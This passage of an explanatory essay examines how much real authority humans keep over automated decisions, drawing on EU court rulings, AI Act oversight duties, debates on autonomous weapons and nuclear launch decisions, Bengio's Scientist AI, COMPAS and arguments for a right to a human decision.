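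The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. The lender made the final decision without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA denied deciding anything. If only the lender's step had counted as a decision, the woman could not have got an explanation from either. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the lender had formal authority but had given up much of its real authority, and the Court attached the legal duties to the score that determined the outcome.

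The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for its ruling to apply. A lender that refuses 99 of every 100 people with low scores clearly relies on it strongly, but one that refuses 70 might have looked at each case or approved the other 30 at random. A lender could also tell its staff to approve a few low scorers to make the process look independent.

### What an explanation has to contain

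A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know how it was made. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check suggested that she might not pay. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

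Suppose an agency starts everyone at 600 points, takes off 40 for each missed payment and adds 5 for each year at the same address. Applicants need 620. Someone with one missed payment and four years at her address scores 580, but would have scored 620 without the missed payment. If the agency tells her this, she can look for a receipt that proves she paid on time. A model with hundreds of inputs is harder to explain this way, because many different changes might reverse the result and the agency chooses which ones to mention.

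The explanation lets her correct a fact about herself, but it gives her no say over whether a missed payment should cost 40 points.

### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let an organisation treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

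AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, objected that the Commission was moving away from a general ban. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* explains that the EU's data protection authorities also wanted to keep the in-principle ban that the Court had confirmed in the SCHUFA case.

The change to the contract exception could matter more than the change from a right to a list. A bank can nearly always employ someone to assess a mortgage, so on a strict reading of the exception, automation is rarely necessary. Under the proposal, the bank could automate every mortgage decision and provide a human reviewer only to customers who asked for one. If it refused 10,000 people and 1 per cent of them asked, a person would review 100 of the refusals.

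National governments negotiate changes to EU law in the Council of the EU. The campaign network EDRi reported in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but an explanatory passage said that an organisation could automate a decision even if a person could also have taken it. Under that approach, the article would still look like a ban, but its exception for contracts would be wider.

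The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on the final law can begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree on a change.

### Overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates how developers build systems. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Developers must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can:

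- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

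These duties give overseers much of what real authority requires, including information and the right to say no. But Article 14 does not limit how many cases one person may oversee. A recruiter who must check 400 applications in four hours has 36 seconds for each, even if she is well trained and can stop the system. Making her aware of automation bias may not help much, since experiments have found that instructions do not reliably prevent it.

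Requiring two people to confirm a match helps most if they make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms one false match in five, and their mistakes are independent, they will both confirm only one in 25. If they look at the same blurred photograph next to the same high confidence score, they may make the same mistake, and then the second check adds little.

Employers and lenders don't have to meet these requirements yet. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council agreed on a new timetable in May. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first covers uses such as hiring and credit, and the second covers AI in products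 that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, until someone significantly changes their design, so the delay exempts more systems.

### Firing by software in California

In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws on AI at work, including a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone, according to CBS News's *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* (2026). As with "solely" in Article 22, the reach of the ban depends largely on what a manager has to do for a decision to no longer count as made by AI alone.

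A bill that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025 would have required a human reviewer whenever an employer relied mainly on software to discipline or dismiss someone. The reviewer would have had to examine the software's output and gather any other relevant information. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends firing a woman because her packing rate has halved. A manager who sees only the packing rate will probably agree. If the manager has to ask around, he may learn that her conveyor belt was broken for two weeks, which was not in the software's data.

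### Meaningful human control of weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Within a year the phrase had become a central theme of United Nations talks.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more exact meaning in 2018. They started from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people are responsible for an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for controlling a machine:

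- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Suppose an automatic gun guards a military camp, and its commander wants it to fire at attackers but spare anyone who surrenders. If the gun fires at everything that moves, it fails the tracking condition, even though the commander switched it on. If it usually distinguishes attackers from people surrendering but mistakes crutches for rifles, and nobody involved knows this, it fails the tracing condition too.

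Neither condition requires a person to approve every shot, so a weapon that acts alone could be under meaningful human control, while one whose officer spends 20 seconds on each target might not be. The test therefore shows whether anyone has real authority much better than a signature does.

The test is less useful against a coup. A drone that reliably attacked a president's opponents would track the president's reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require moral reasons, which should rule this out, but engineers would still have to know whose moral reasons count. If they are those of whoever commands the drone, meaningful human control may leave all the power with one person, even though it keeps power from the machine.

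Liu and Xu report that governments broadly accept the ideal of "meaningful human control" over weapons but disagree about how to apply it. They also report that the United States has criticised the phrase as subjective and ambiguous. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each target.

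Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. They asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. As the conference approached, they still had no treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The UN General Assembly votes by majority, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2024, 166 countries supported a General Assembly resolution to continue discussing the weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

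### The decision to launch nuclear weapons

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar did not confirm the launches. Sunlight reflected by clouds had triggered the alarm.

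Petrov decided what to report and had no authority to launch anything. But if he had reported an attack, his superiors would have had a few minutes to respond, with little other information.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. These are political statements, with no inspections to enforce them. They also cover only the decision to use the weapons, and Petrov's job was to judge whether an alarm was real. A government could keep its promise and still replace Petrov with software that sent every alarm straight to the president. The president would still have the formal right to decide, but might be deciding on the basis of a false alarm showing five incoming missiles.

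Someone has to question an attack alarm because real attacks are so rare. Suppose a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years, and a real attack happens on one day in a million. In a million days, there will be about 100 false alarms and one real attack. Even if the system never misses an attack, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. To tell whether it is, a president needs evidence from a separate source, such as radar, and enough time to consider it.

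Petrov's case does not prove that people judge alarms better than machines. He later told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers taught to obey, and that it was lucky he was on duty that night. Engineers could also program a machine to treat an attack with only five missiles as a possible false alarm. But a person can doubt an alarm for a reason no engineer anticipated, and no decision is harder to reverse than a mistaken launch.

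### AI that only answers questions

Some researchers would reserve decisions for people by building AI that does not act. Margaryan cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should make intelligent tools that help people flourish, not proxies for human agency. Such a tool might estimate the cost and effect of five flood defences for a town and let the residents choose one. Ober and Tasioulas draw on Aristotle, who thought that people live well partly by reasoning and deciding together. On that view, the residents would lose something even if a machine chose well for them.

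In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a technical way to reserve decisions for people. One part of their "Scientist AI" would produce theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would learn to explain the world rather than to please people or complete tasks, and it would have no goals of its own.

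Its answers would take account of uncertainty by averaging over the theories. If *T* stands for a theory, the chance that an action causes harm is

P(harm) = Σ P(*T*) × P(harm if *T* is true),

where P(*T*) is the probability of the theory given the data, and the sum covers all the theories. Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and implies a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, while a rival theory has a probability of 0.1 and implies a 30 per cent chance. The total is

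0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 per cent. A system that trusted only the likelier theory would have put the risk at 0.1 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues suggest using Scientist AI to guard other AI systems. The guard would block an AI agent's proposed action if the chance of harm was above a limit, such as 1 per cent. This could make agents safer, but the guard would decide cases by applying a rule without human approval, as a credit-scoring system does. Whoever set the limit and defined "harm" would have power over everyone who used the agents.

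Users could still delegate decisions to a system without goals. An investor could ask it which trade was most likely to make money and connect its answers to a program that placed the orders, and competition would give her a reason to do so.

### Advice that people always follow

People can also give up a decision while carrying out every action themselves. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its makers did not intend it to decide cases on its own, but she writes that it has often done so.

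Someone who follows a system's advice every time has not necessarily delegated the decision to it. Suppose two doctors each follow a system's advice about the dose of a drug in 100 cases, and the advice is always right. One checks each dose against the patient's weight and kidney function, while the other copies the number. If the system then recommends ten times the correct dose, the doctor who checks will refuse to give it, so she has had real authority all along. The other doctor has delegated the decision, but nobody could have learned this from the first 100 cases because the two doctors' records were identical.

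A hospital could test whether doctors check an AI's recommendations by occasionally showing them a wrong dose in a simulated case. The SCHUFA judgment relies on cruder evidence, because a court usually has only the record of what lenders did with the scores. It could therefore treat a lender who reviews accurate scores and agrees with them like one who accepts them without checking. This mistake is probably safer for the borrower, since she has a right to an explanation in either case.

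### The case for letting machines decide

Keeping a decision for people is a poor safeguard if people make it badly. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum cases, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants while another in the same court granted it to 88 per cent. For many applicants, the choice of judge must have mattered more than anything they said. Software that applied one rule to everybody would remove this kind of luck, and could decide in a day a case that might otherwise take years.

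Machines may also make fewer mistakes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied how New York City judges decided which defendants to jail before trial. They estimated that if judges had strictly followed an algorithm's predictions, they could have jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people without more defendants failing to appear in court. This was a simulation, and real judges may have had good reasons that were not in the data. But even a quarter of that reduction would have kept many people out of jail before trial.

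Susienka answers that software only looks neutral, because people choose its data, its purpose and which mistakes it should avoid. For example, a bank may prefer to turn away some reliable borrowers to avoid a few bad ones. She also reports that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The software's owner rejects many of the criticisms, and she notes that much depends on what fairness means.

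The arithmetic shows why they can disagree. Suppose a program assesses 1,000 people from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People the program rates as high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, people who will reoffend | 300 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
| People who will not reoffend but get a high rating | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

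A high rating means the same thing in both groups, because 60 per cent of the people who get one will reoffend. The program also identifies 60 per cent of future reoffenders in each group. But among people who will not reoffend, those in Group A are more than twice as likely as those in Group B to get a high rating. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, nobody can remove that difference while keeping the other two figures equal, except in special cases such as a program that makes no mistakes. Somebody therefore has to choose which kind of fairness matters most. A legislature could make that choice openly for every court, which would be better than hundreds of judges making it without noticing. If the legislature leaves the choice to the software company, the company's engineers will make it.

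### Decisions that people owe one another

Susienka's main argument would hold even if the software were perfectly accurate and fair, whereas the responsibility gap arises only when there has been a mistake. She thinks someone sentenced to life in prison deserves a decision from a person who understands what the sentence means for that particular person's life, which she calls bearing the moral weight. A machine cannot do this, so in her view even a correct sentence from a machine fails to respect the prisoner.

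She adds that judges, doctors and citizens harm themselves by handing over such decisions, because they lose the ability to make them and stop taking responsibility for their own society. She therefore supports a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and wants the public to debate which ones.

Some people would gladly give up the right to a human decision. An asylum seeker who has drawn the judge with the 5 per cent record may prefer a fair machine to human recognition. The legal scholar Aziz Huq concluded in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might often be preferable. A tired official's 20-second review also has little moral value. If Susienka is right about what people owe one another, a right to a human decision has to include a right to some of that human's time.

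Automation could help free up time for the decisions reserved for people. Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 applications and 2,500 staff hours to decide them, or 15 minutes each. If software may approve applications but only a person may refuse one, and the software approves 8,000, staff have 75 minutes for each of the remaining 2,000. Most applicants get their money sooner, and no application is refused until a person has considered it.

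But the staff would soon realise that the software had approved none of the files they received, and they might start refusing people by habit. The office could prevent this by mixing in 500 unmarked files, chosen at random from those the software would have approved. The staff would then have an hour for each file and no reason to assume it should be refused.
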